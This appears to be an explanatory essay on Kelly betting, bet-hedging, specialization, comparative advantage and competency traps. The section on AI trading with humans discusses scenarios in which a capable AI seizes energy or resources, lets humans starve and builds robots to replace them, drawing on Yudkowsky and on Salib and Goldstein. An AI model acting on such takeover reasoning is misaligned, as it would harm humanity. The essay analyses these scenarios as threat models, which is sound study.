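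| Stake | Average gain per bet | Log growth per bet | Wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.015 | 450 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.020 | 749 |
| 30% | 6% | 0.015 | 437 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.002 | 78 |
| 100% | 20% | −∞ | 0 |

The average gain keeps rising with the stake, but typical wealth stops growing at a stake of about 39%. Halving the best stake keeps three-quarters of the growth, while doubling it loses all of it. This matters because gamblers rarely know their true chances. One who believes the chance is 60% when it is really 55% will stake 20%, and their typical wealth will not grow.

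Kelly notes that the rule requires the freedom to vary the amount invested, but a firm usually can't build a fraction of a factory. If the only choice were to stake 40% of wealth or nothing, a gambler who wanted growth should turn down this bet every time, even though the odds are favorable. A large firm could accept a project of the same size and odds because it would stake a smaller share of its wealth.

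For other odds, the best stake is the average gain per dollar bet divided by the odds. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) gives the example of bets that gain 14% on average. The best stake is 14% at even odds but only 2.8% at odds of 5 to 1, where the gambler loses much more often.

### What is a signal worth?

The best stake rises with the chance of winning:

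| Chance of winning | Best stake | Log growth per bet | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.131 | 0.189 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.368 | 0.531 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.637 | 0.919 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.693 | 1.000 |

A gambler should stake everything only when certain of winning. Even with a 99% chance of winning, the gambler should hold back 2% of the money, because someone who loses everything has nothing left to bet.

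The last column comes from Kelly's original problem. A gambler has a private wire that reports the results of baseball games before anybody else hears them. The teams are equally matched and the bets are at even odds, so without the wire the gambler's wealth would not grow. If the wire is always right, the gambler can double their wealth with every game. If the wire sometimes garbles the result, the best growth rate equals the rate at which the wire transmits information, which Claude Shannon had defined in 1948. Shannon measured information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. The growth column uses natural logarithms and the information column uses base 2, so each growth figure is 0.693 times the information figure.

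If the bookmaker doesn't take a cut, the increase in growth equals the information even if the odds are unfair. The gambler can then ignore the posted odds and divide all of the money among the possible results in proportion to their probabilities. At even odds, putting 60% on the favorite and 40% on the other team has the same effect as betting 20% on the favorite and keeping 80% in cash.

In *The fitness value of information*, Matina Donaldson-Matasci, Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann applied Kelly's result to evolution. They consider two environments and two types of offspring, each of which can survive in only a different one of the two. Without a signal of which environment is coming, the best strategy is to produce each type in proportion to the probability of its environment, so some offspring always die. With a perfect signal, every offspring can be the right type. If the environments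 are equally likely, the signal doubles the lineage's growth factor, regardless of how many offspring each survivor leaves.

That result holds only if offspring of the wrong type die. If they merely do badly, offspring should no longer be divided in proportion to probability, as Tal and Tran (2020) point out in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*. In the rainfall example, half the years are dry, but only 44% of the diversified hedger's offspring should be dry-year specialists.

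Information is also worth less in such cases. A perfect forecast would let the plants in that example score 1.0 every year instead of 0.795. That would raise log growth by 0.23, a third of the 0.69 of information that the forecast carries. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues proved that the gain can't exceed the amount of information. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025), which models self-replicating individuals in a fluctuating environment, finds that more information always increases growth, but each addition increases it by less than the one before.

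### Is the fastest growth always the best aim?

Kelly's gambler will almost certainly overtake anyone who uses a different fixed stake if the betting goes on long enough. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), the economist Paul Samuelson accepted this but denied that everyone should bet as Kelly recommends. The best stake for a person depends on how much they value each possible result, which economists express as a utility function. The Kelly stake maximizes expected utility if utility is the logarithm of wealth, but not in general.

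At even odds with a 60% chance of winning, a gambler whose utility is the square root of wealth should stake about 38% of their wealth on each bet, even though typical wealth barely grows at that level. A more cautious gambler, whose utility is −1 divided by wealth, should stake about 10%. Neither should move toward the Kelly stake of 20% as the number of bets increases. The bolder gambler expects to end up with less than the Kelly gambler nearly always, but considers the rare enormous win worth it. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, Samuelson conceded that the Kelly investor would almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

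Ziemba, who defends Kelly betting, agrees that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He reports a simulation in which a bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an average gain of 14%. Over 1,000 runs, betting the Kelly stake produced a median final amount of $17,269 and multiplied the starting money more than a hundredfold in 166 runs, but the worst run ended with $18. Betting half the Kelly stake lowered the median to $8,043 but raised the share of runs that ended ahead from 87% to 95%, and the worst run ended with $145.

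A long-run advantage can also take a very long time to appear, as *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* shows for risky investments. With the 60% bet, a gambler who stakes 20% needs roughly 1,000 bets to have a 95% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 10%.

*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* defends the logarithm as a way to calculate how fast wealth grows over time, rather than as a description of anyone's tastes. An experiment reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* gives this view some support. People chose roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiplied their wealth, and roughly as if they had linear utility when gains and losses were added to it. This suggests that people's attitude to risk adapts to how wealth accumulates, but it doesn't answer Samuelson, who asked what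 someone with different tastes should do.

Samuelson's objection has less force in biology, because natural selection doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. In a very large population, the type with the highest geometric mean fitness eventually takes over. Tal and Tran modeled lineages that compete to be larger after a limited number of generations, and found that the Kelly strategy was still an equilibrium as long as the risk of extinction was low. But in a small population, a run of bad years can wipe out a fast-growing line before its advantage shows. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* discusses an earlier result for populations of about 100, in which a difference of about 0.01 in geometric mean fitness was too small to predict which type would take over.

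### When is there less reason to hedge?

The case for hedging depends on results multiplying over many periods, because a gambler who will bet only once has no later bets to protect. Kelly acknowledged that if the game will stop, the right stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune. Someone who values each extra dollar equally should stake everything on a single bet with a 60% chance of winning.

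The reason to divide the stake also disappears if gains don't feed back into later stakes. Kelly imagines a gambler whose wife allows him a dollar a week for betting but won't let him reinvest the winnings. Each week he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return. With the 60% bet he gains 20 cents a week on average, and losing the dollar one week doesn't reduce what he can stake the next.

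*Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) draws a similar distinction in biology. Bet-hedging evolves in response to variation between generations, where effects multiply. Within one lifetime, the results of separate breeding attempts or meals are often additive, although animals may still insure themselves against bad outcomes.

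Independent risks weaken the case for dividing a stake, even when growth is multiplicative. Starrfelt and Kokko imagine a mother who can lay two eggs in one nest or split them between two, where each nest has a 50% chance of flooding. Using two nests makes the number of her young that survive less variable. But if floods strike nests independently and the population is large, about half the nests of each type of mother survive every year, so both types average the same number of surviving young. Selection would then oppose building a second nest if the effort reduced that average even slightly.

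The same effect can let the specialist that multiplies by 2.0 or 0.4 overtake the generalist that grows by 5%. Suppose the specialist spreads its seeds equally over several patches each year, each with its own weather. With two patches its geometric mean rises from 0.89 to 1.04, and with three it reaches 1.09, which beats the generalist. With ten it is 1.17, close to the ordinary average of 1.2, even though no individual plant has become safer or more flexible.

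Researchers disagree somewhat about how far this argument applies in nature. *Bet-hedging as a complex interaction among developmental instability, environmental heterogeneity, dispersal* reports simulations in which differences between places favored about as much random variation among offspring as differences between years did, contrary to Starrfelt and Kokko. The disagreement may come from how far offspring travel. Starrfelt and Kokko's argument assumes a large, well-mixed population, but if offspring stay near their parents, relatives share local weather and their risks are no longer independent.

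Shared risks limit how much protection copies can provide, however many there are. A company with ten bottling plants in different towns has spread its risk of fire, but all ten plants would lose business if people stopped buying bottled drinks.

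## When does trade make specialization better than self-sufficiency?

Trade lets people produce one thing and still use many. A farmer who grows only wheat can have shoes, coal and medicine as long as other people will exchange them for wheat. The farmer gets much of the benefit of being a generalist without having to produce each of these goods, but comes to depend on trading partners.

### Why does dividing the work raise output?

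Adam Smith began *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with the division of labor, which he thought had raised productivity more than anything else. His example was a pin factory where different workers drew out the wire, straightened it and cut it.

Specialization is better partly because it reduces how much each person has to learn. In *Specialization and Human Capital*, Rosen (1983) argued that learning a skill takes the same investment however much the learner later uses it, so the return on learning rises with use. Suppose two neighbors both need plumbing and bookkeeping, and each skill takes 200 hours to learn. They spend 800 hours in total if both learn both skills, but only 400 if each learns one and does that work for both households. They gain from specializing even if they start with identical abilities.

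Specialists also have more reason to learn their skill well. Becker and Murphy built a model around this in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first published in 1992). A simple example is a product made of two parts, where each worker has 40 hours and every hour spent learning to make a part raises the worker's output of that part by one an hour. A worker alone spends 10 hours learning to make each part and 10 hours making it, and finishes 100 products. Two specialists each spend 20 hours learning to make one part and 20 hours making it. Together they finish 400 products, or 200 per worker.

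However, the time spent learning cannot be recovered. *Specialized Careers* (2014) notes that a person assigned to one task may turn out to have little ability at it.

### How can both sides gain if one is better at everything?

Specialization is also better than self-sufficiency when the trading partners differ from the start. In David Ricardo's 1817 example, a unit of cloth takes 100 hours of work in England and 90 in Portugal, and a unit of wine takes 120 hours in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal needs less work for both goods, so it has an absolute advantage in both.

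*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (Sherrinford, 2024) explains comparative advantage with an example in which, without trade, England works 220 hours to make one unit of cloth and one of wine, and Portugal works 170 hours to make the same. If England instead makes two units of cloth and Portugal makes two of wine, they can swap one unit of cloth for one of wine. Both then have the same goods as before, but England works 200 hours and Portugal 160.

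England and Portugal both gain because their opportunity costs differ. To make a unit of wine, England gives up 1.2 units of cloth, while Portugal gives up only 0.89. Portugal therefore has a comparative advantage in wine, and England in cloth. Any price for wine between 0.89 and 1.2 units of cloth benefits both. If both countries gave up the same amount of cloth per unit of wine, they would gain nothing from this trade, however productive either was.

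If the trade ended, England would have to replant its vineyards to make wine again. If these are yearly amounts and replanting would take 60 hours of work, giving up the vineyards saves labor overall only if the trade lasts more than three years.

### What limits specialization?

Smith thought the size of the market was the main limit on specialization, since a village may be too small to keep a specialist busy. Becker and Murphy think the cost of coordinating specialists usually matters more. In a larger team, each member gets a smaller share of the output and so has more reason to shirk. A larger team also has more people who could hold up the rest, and more chances for a misunderstanding to stop production.

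In their model, net output per person in a team of n workers is

y = g·n^θ − λ·n^β

Here g depends on technology and general knowledge, θ measures how much specialized learning raises productivity, and λ and β determine the cost of coordination. If β is greater than θ, costs eventually rise faster than benefits, and the best team size is [θg/(βλ)]^(1/(β − θ)). The table uses g = 10, θ = 0.5, λ = 1 and β = 1.

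| Team size | Output per person | Coordination cost per person | Net output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 9 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 49 | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The best team has 25 members. In a market of only nine workers, the size of the market would limit the team, as Smith argued, but in any market of more than 25, the cost of coordination sets the limit. Halving that cost would raise the best team size to 100 and net output to 50 per person. Doubling g would also raise the best team size to 100, but would raise net output to 100 per person.

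Becker and Murphy use the effect of g to explain why specialization has grown over time. More knowledge makes specialization more valuable, and specialists then add to knowledge. Probably no more than 15% of doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of US doctors when Becker and Murphy wrote.

Their examples also suggest why some jobs stay broad. Most pediatricians treat all kinds of childhood illness, because parents often don't know what is wrong with a child and would have to visit several narrow specialists to find out. Some pediatricians specialize in liver disease or cancer, which take a lot of knowledge to detect and treat. Even Smith's pin industry had several factories, which could have merged and divided the work further if market size had been the only limit.

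These examples don't settle how much each limit matters. Becker and Murphy concede that the pin factories may have served different local markets or made pins of different quality. Cities have more specialists than small towns, but they have both larger markets and easier coordination.

### When do AI agents divide the work?

Software agents learning to work together face a similar choice. In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where the two must deliver soups as quickly as possible. In a specialist team, one agent might fill the pot while the other fetches bowls and serves. In a generalist team, each agent makes soups from start to finish.

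To predict which kind of team would emerge, they adapted Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much extra processors can speed up a job. If a fraction f of the job can be speeded up by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1/[(1 − f) + f/s]

Suppose the work at the pot takes 40% of the time needed to make a soup. With only one pot, a second agent can halve the time spent on the other 60% but can't speed up the work at the pot. Two generalists are then about 1.43 times as fast as one (1/(0.4 + 0.6/2)). With a second pot, they are twice as fast. Mieczkowski and colleagues calculated a speed-up for each step separately, allowing for narrow passages as well as shared equipment. They expected agents to specialize when the overall speed-up was low, because generalists would get in each other's way.

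The specialization score runs from 0, when both agents perform the same mix of actions, to 1, when their actions don't overlap. The first experiment used 3,200 kitchens with 14 floor plans, five recipes and varying equipment. About 75% of the teams scored at least 0.5, and 49% above 0.9. The average score was 0.77 with one pot and 0.57 with two. It rose from 0.61 in the least congested floor plans to 0.86 in the most congested.

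The predicted speed-up had a correlation of −0.49 with specialization, so the theory explained only a limited part of the variation. It was right 93% of the time when it predicted a team of specialists but only 46% of the time when it predicted a team of generalists. Agents also specialized more in larger kitchens, which the theory had not predicted.

The second experiment therefore kept every kitchen at five squares by five. Of the 140 teams, 58% were specialists, and the correlation strengthened to −0.67. The average score was 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two. The theory now classified 91% of the test cases correctly, although the reported figures are consistent with a test set of only 11 cases and one mistake. Changing the kitchen alone changed how the agents divided the work, without any reward for specializing.

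The third experiment enlarged the kitchen, and the agents became more specialized even though the fastest strategy was still for both to be generalists. In the smallest kitchen, teams making three-onion soup had an average specialization score of 0.31 and an average reward of 13.7. In the largest, where they had more floor to explore, specialization rose to 0.75 and the reward fell to 6.7.

Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that agents settle on specialist roles when exploring is difficult. An agent that only serves soup has fewer routes and actions to learn than one that does everything. They report in their summary that specialization also rose when the area to explore stayed the same, but their detailed results don't show this. In larger kitchens where the extra space was out of reach, rewards for three-onion soup still tended to fall, but specialization didn't rise.

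The theory assumes that all agents are equally capable and can switch tasks without penalty. It also leaves out the gain that Smith and Rosen emphasized, which is getting faster at a task by concentrating on it. The experiments therefore show how crowding and the difficulty of learning affect specialization, but not how much agents gain from practicing one job.

### Would a capable AI trade with humans?

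Some people expect humans and AI to trade even if AI becomes better at everything, because comparative advantage doesn't depend on how much more productive one partner is than the other. Suppose an AI can make 100 X or 50 Y in an hour, and a human can make 1 X or 2 Y. The AI gives up 2 X for each Y it makes, while the human gives up only half an X.

If they trade one for one, the human spends an hour making 2 Y and exchanges them for 2 X, twice what the human could have made alone. The AI would have given up 4 X to make those 2 Y itself, so the trade saves it 2 X an hour.

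But if the energy that supports the human would let the AI make 10 more X an hour, the AI gains more by taking the energy. A lower wage wouldn't change this, because even a human who worked for nothing would save the AI only 4 X.

The comparison is clearer in AI time. An hour of human work saves the AI 0.04 hours, the time it needs to make 2 Y, while the energy would run the AI for an extra 0.1 hours. If the AI became ten times better at making X, both amounts of time would be worth ten times as much, so the AI would still gain more by taking the energy. If it became better at making Y, human work would save it even less time.

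*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a human needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the AI trades two hamburgers for one of the human's videos, it gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the human used.

The answer changes if the AI has plenty of energy but not enough chips. Taking the human's energy would then gain it nothing, while human work would still free some of its chips for better uses. Salib and Goldstein (2026) rely on this possibility in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers and which could maintain its own servers more efficiently than humans can. It might still hire humans to maintain them because every hour of computing is so valuable to it.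 They credit the economist Noah Smith with a similar argument.

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, accept that the argument fails if the AI is short of something humans need to live. An AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that more capable AIs will face fewer such conflicts, for example because an AI that could build fusion reactors would be short only of chips. But the chip shortage may not last, because the AI could use energy, land and materials to make more. It might also build robots to replace human workers.

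The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to take the resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he calculates that an AI that captured all the Sun's energy would give up about 0.000000045% of it by leaving Earth its sunlight. This is like asking Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. The request is tiny, but Arnault has no reason to agree unless he wants to. Offering him something in return works only if he can't get it more cheaply elsewhere.

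Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's arithmetic but points out that it assumes each side's labor will continue to exist. When Europeans reached the Americas, the inhabitants' labor was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. Similarly, comparative advantage doesn't imply that humans can produce more from Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence could.

His conclusion also requires that at least one powerful AI always wants more resources and doesn't care about humans. He expects this because companies train AIs to solve ever harder problems, which rewards persistence. If an AI did care, he notes, it could keep all of humanity alive on about 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

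### Can legal rights make cooperation pay?

Salib and Goldstein think the law should make trade possible before AIs become that powerful. Under present law an AI is property, so its owner can shut it down and nobody has to keep a promise to it. They model the resulting conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If one attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

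"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A treaty not to attack would be unenforceable, since an attack might leave no court to enforce it, but courts could enforce small bargains, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 bargains are worth more to either side than the 5,000 it would gain from a successful attack.

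That calculation gives distant trades the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would only increase the number of trades required. But if each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000. Cooperation therefore depends on both sides having a long horizon or trading very often.

The model also treats the gain from an attack as happening only once. In the example with X and Y, the AI would gain 10 X an hour from the energy and lose only the 2 X an hour it was saving through trade. If it lost 80,000 X in the conflict, it would make up the loss in about 14 months. A long horizon would then make taking the resources more attractive.

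Conflict can still be too destructive or too risky. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war between humans and an AI would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can therefore expect 40% from war, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gives them more than that. But the division they would accept depends on their relative power. If the AI had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect 72% from war, and a peaceful division would leave humans with at most 28%.

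Some evidence from human societies suggests that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite a randomized trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. We can infer little from this evidence about an AI that could defeat its partners with little loss to itself or replace their labor with copies of itself.

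Salib and Goldstein concede that no rights would restrain an AI so powerful that it had little to lose from conflict and nothing to gain from trade. Giving AIs rights could also help them become that powerful, so Salib and Goldstein would not give them a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They would also make AIs' rights conditional on not using their wealth to become more dangerous. For less powerful AIs, they argue that conflict is likely even without rights, so granting rights is more likely to prevent conflict than to cause it.

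### What would property rights protect?

Ricardo's argument guarantees gains for both sides only if each can refuse to trade and keep what it has. Sherrinford illustrates this with an alternative history in which England conquers Portugal. England would still want the Portuguese to make wine, because that uses their labor efficiently, but whether they benefited would depend on England. Horses never had the right to refuse either, and according to a reader's comment on Sherrinford's essay, their number in the US fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959 and has since recovered to about 6.65 million.

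In the X and Y example, a human with enforceable property rights to the energy could keep it, or sell some of it for close to what it is worth to the AI. If the human had no such rights, the AI could take the energy without paying.

But property rights don't guarantee a living wage. A human who owned no energy could earn at most 4 X an hour, while AIs would pay up to 10 X for the energy the human needs to live, so the human could starve even if everyone obeyed the law. *On comparative advantage and AGI* raises the question of how people without capital would survive if AI outcompeted their labor. They would need income from something other than work, such as a share of AI ownership or a public payment.

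That conclusion assumes that AI can fully replace human work. In a discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one commenter argues that if it can, the resources that support humans would be better used to produce more AI labor. Another replies that full replacement is "a very big if", because being better at a narrowly defined job is not enough. If people still want some work done by humans, wages for that work could stay high however capable AI becomes.

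The AI's dependence on humans could protect them even where the law is weak. In the X and Y example, the AI depends on them very little because it can make Y itself at once. If it instead needed two years to build robots that could run its power stations, it could lose far more by attacking before then than it would gain in energy. But the AI would also have a reason to build those robots, much as a firm might build its own plant so that a supplier can't exploit its dependence. Once the robots were working, the humans would lose this protection, and if they had specialized in serving the AI, they might also have lost the skills and equipment to support themselves.

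## Why do organizations become trapped by what they do well?

People and firms that concentrate on one task usually get better at it, which is one of the gains from specialization. But getting better at one method also makes the alternatives look worse by comparison, so an organization can keep using an inferior method just because it has had so much practice with it.

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe a competency trap, in which an organization gets good results from an inferior procedure, so it keeps practicing that one and never gains enough experience with a better procedure to make it worth using. They think whole societies can fall into such traps, citing the standard typewriter keyboard and the gasoline engine.

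### How does practice create a trap?

Research on aircraft factories in the 1930s and 1940s found that the labor needed to build an airframe fell as the factory built more of them. Levitt and March give the usual formula:

C_n = C_1 · n^(−a)

Here C_n is the labor cost of the nth airframe, and a measures how quickly that cost falls as the factory builds more. If a is about 0.32, the cost falls by 20% each time the total number built doubles.

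Suppose the first unit costs 100 with a firm's old method and 60 with a new one, and both methods improve at this rate. With equal experience, the new method is always 40% cheaper, but the firm has to compare a method it has practiced with one it has never used.

| Units already made with the old method | Cost of the next unit, old method | Cost of the first unit, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 |
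| 4 | 59.6 | 60 |
| 16 | 40.2 | 60 |
| 64 | 26.1 | 60 |

After four units, the old method is already slightly cheaper than a first attempt at the new one. If the firm switched after 64 units, it would have to make 17 units with the new method before that method became cheaper per unit than the old one would have been by then, and 55 to recover the extra cost of switching. A firm that expects to make only 40 more units should therefore keep the old method. A firm that expects to make thousands should switch, and would be in a competency trap if it gave up after a few expensive attempts.

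Levitt and March add that an inferior method is unlikely to last if the alternative is much better. In this example, a new method whose first unit cost 20 would look better immediately. Learning a new method quickly also reduces the risk of getting trapped, but choosing quickly between methods increases it.

### How does the horizon affect the value of trying something new?

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), James March argued that the returns from exploration are less certain and take longer to arrive than those from exploitation. Exploring is therefore worth more to an agent with a longer horizon.

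Suppose a known method yields 0.6 a turn. An untried method yields a fixed amount that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and one trial reveals it. The trial yields 0.5 on average, 0.1 less than the known method. There is a 40% chance that the new method is better, in which case it yields 0.8 on average. Otherwise the agent goes back to the known method. Each later turn then yields 0.68 on average, a gain of 0.08.

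| Turns remaining | Always use the known method | Try the other once, then use the better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.62 |

The trial is worthwhile if at least three turns remain. Like the pilot plant discussed earlier, it loses money on average but reveals something the agent could not learn by waiting.

If the known method pays m, where m is between 0.5 and 1, the trial is worthwhile when the number of turns remaining is more than

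1 + (2m − 1)/(1 − m)²

Exploring is worthwhile for an agent whose known method yields 0.7 only if it has at least six turns left. At a yield of 0.8 it needs 17 turns, and at 0.9 it needs 82. If practice has raised the known method's yield from 0.6 to 0.8, an agent with ten turns left is right to stop exploring. It has correctly compared what it could lose by trying something new with the likely benefit, so it isn't trapped.

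What an organization does well can become a trap if the decision-maker has a shorter horizon than the organization. A manager who expects to change jobs after two turns has no reason to run the trial, even if the firm will use the result for eight more turns.

### What are core rigidities?

The strengths that make a firm good at its present business can also hinder a new one. In *Core capabilities and core rigidities*, Leonard-Barton (1992) called strengths that become a hindrance "core rigidities". She drew on 20 projects to develop new products and processes at five firms, including Ford and Hewlett-Packard. She divided a firm's core capabilities into technical systems, employees' skills, management systems and values.

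Huang and Fukushima (2016) complain in *Core Rigidities of Knowledge Set in Product Development* that later researchers have mostly ignored these four parts and treated rigidity simply as the bad side of a capability. The division is useful because a firm can change some parts without changing the others. For example, it can hire new engineers but still judge their work by the standards of the old business.

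The instant-camera company Polaroid is a good example. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) examines how it responded to digital photography. Polaroid sold its cameras at or below cost and made its profits from film. It also believed in long, ambitious research projects. One of them, the SX-70 camera, took eight and a half years and cost $500 million, according to a lecture by Michael Davies at MIT.

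Polaroid set up a digital imaging group in 1981, and by 1989 the company was spending more than 40% of its research budget on digital imaging. According to Gavetti's *The Business Case For An Open Mind* (Tuck School of Business), the group had a working consumer digital camera by 1993, arguably the first with a million pixels. But digital cameras use no film, and senior managers were unwilling to give up the business model that had made the company successful. Polaroid did not launch a digital camera until 1996, priced at roughly $3,000 to $5,000. Its established products still brought in more than 90% of its revenue in 1997, and it went bankrupt in 2001.

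In Leonard-Barton's terms, Polaroid had changed its technical systems and skills but not its beliefs about how to make money. Its faith in research helped it develop the new technology, but the company was reluctant to sell the result because it still expected to profit from film.

Polaroid's late start doesn't fully explain its failure, though. Imperial College London notes that the company was a top seller of digital cameras by the late 1990s and attributes its decline to the lack of a sustainable business model. Selling more cameras could not save Polaroid unless they earned enough to replace its profits from film.

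Kodak's history is another reason for caution. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, examined half a century of the company's records and found little evidence of inertia, although many people regard Kodak as a typical victim of it. Kodak spent heavily on research, sold several digital products, bought firms with promising imaging technologies and, from the 1980s, had separate business units for digital technology. It still went bankrupt, but bankruptcy alone doesn't show that a firm was in a competency trap, because a firm can explore for decades and find nothing as profitable as the business it is losing.

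### Can a group learn too quickly?

Organizations face a further problem because their members learn from one another. March studied this by simulating an organization of 50 members on a computer. The world they try to understand has 30 features, each set at random to 1 or −1. For each feature, a member believes it is 1, believes it is −1, or has no opinion. These beliefs are also random at the start, so the average member is right about ten features, wrong about ten and undecided about ten.

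The organization also has a "code", which stands for its official beliefs, rules and procedures. At the start the code contains no opinions. Two things then happen in each period:

- When a member disagrees with an opinion in the code, the member adopts the code's opinion with probability p₁.
- The code moves toward the beliefs of members who are right about more features than it is. If most of these members disagree with the code on a feature, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)^k, where k is the number who disagree minus the number who don't. If p₂ is 0.5 and k is 3, for example, the probability is 87.5%.

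Nobody observes the world directly. The code improves as it is revised to match well-informed members, and the members improve by copying the code. Eventually the code and all the members match on every feature, rightly or wrongly, and learning stops because no differences remain to learn from.

March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of settings. The organization's final beliefs were most accurate when members adopted the code slowly but the code changed quickly. If p₁, the chance that a member adopts the code's belief in a given period, is 0.9, a member who disagrees with an unchanging code has a 1% chance of still disagreeing after two periods. If p₁ is 0.1, the chance is 81%. Slow learning therefore gives a correct minority opinion more time to influence the code.

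An organization with a mix of fast and slow learners also did better than one where everyone learned at the mix's average rate. But before everyone agreed, most of the benefit came from the slow learners and went to the fast ones. Members therefore have little personal reason to learn slowly, even though the organization needs some who do.

Replacing members can have a similar effect. If members learned the code quickly, moderate turnover made the code more accurate after 20 periods. The average recruit knew less than the person they replaced, but some recruits were right where the code was wrong. If members learned the code slowly, turnover made it less accurate, because people left before they had learned much.

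Turnover matters more when the world changes. In one set of runs, March gave each feature a 2% chance of flipping each period, so about half had flipped at least once within 35 periods. Without turnover, the code improved at first but eventually became no more accurate than chance, because once everyone agreed, nothing could correct a belief that had become false. When 10% of members left each period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

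The simulation assumes that the organization's code can draw on whoever is better informed, even though nobody can check beliefs against the world. Real organizations may instead listen to people who are merely senior or confident. The simulation supports keeping some disagreement, but a particular firm can't use it to decide how many people to replace.

March also showed that learning can harm an organization when only the best competitor wins. Suppose each rival's performance follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while a firm that has perfected its methods scores exactly 0.2 every time. That firm beats a single rival 58% of the time. Against ten rivals, it comes first only 0.4% of the time, while a firm with the same distribution as its rivals would win 9% of the time. To match that 9%, the reliable firm would need to score about 0.8. A firm that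 must beat many competitors may therefore do better with a risky new method than with a reliable old one.

### Does faster change call for more exploration?

Change makes existing knowledge less useful, but it does not necessarily justify more exploration. Posen and Levinthal (2012) point out in *Chasing a Moving Target* that if change continues, new knowledge will soon become out of date too.

The trial example shows how this can happen. Suppose the known method always yields 0.6, but the other method's payoff changes at random every two turns. A trial loses 0.1 on average and leaves only one turn to use the result, for an average gain of 0.08. Because the gain is smaller than the loss, a trial is never worthwhile, even if the agent has a thousand turns left. If the payoff changed every three turns, the average gain would be 0.16 and a trial would be worthwhile.

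Posen and Levinthal studied this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of exploration. In each period, the organization chooses one of ten alternatives, each with its own unknown chance of success, and learns only about the one it chooses. In some periods a shock occurs, and each alternative then has a 50% chance of getting a new success rate. At the lowest nonzero level of turbulence, shocks occur in 0.5% of periods, so a success rate lasts 400 periods on average. At the highest level, shocks occur in 32% of periods, and a success rate lasts about six periods on average.

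After 500 periods, the best amount of exploration was higher with a little turbulence than with none, but it fell as turbulence increased further. Posen and Levinthal also found that turbulence makes organizations switch more often even if they haven't decided to explore more, because the alternative they thought was best starts to do worse than they expected and the others look better by comparison.

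LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014), in *Pack Light on the Move*, repeated the simulation and corrected two problems. One was that 500 periods were too few to show the long-run result, so they extended the simulation to 5,000. The best amount of exploration then fell steadily as turbulence increased from its lowest nonzero level.

The other problem was that the simulated organization never discarded old evidence. If an alternative with a long record of success became worse, the organization needed a long series of failures to notice. LiCalzi and Marchiori had the organization compare the earlier and later halves of an alternative's record once the record contained at least 30 results. The more the halves differed, the more likely the organization was to discard the earlier one. When it did, it also dropped its opinions of alternatives it had not tried since the previous time it discarded evidence.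 This improved performance considerably in changing environments.

Even when nothing changed, discarding evidence raised the success rate of the organizations that explored least from about 75% to 80% over 5,000 periods. Under the original rule, these organizations tended to abandon alternatives that failed on the first few attempts, and tried 89% of the alternatives fewer than 15 times. Discarding evidence reduced that share to 63%. An organization can therefore get stuck with an inferior alternative because of early bad luck, even if practice has no effect on how well any alternative works.

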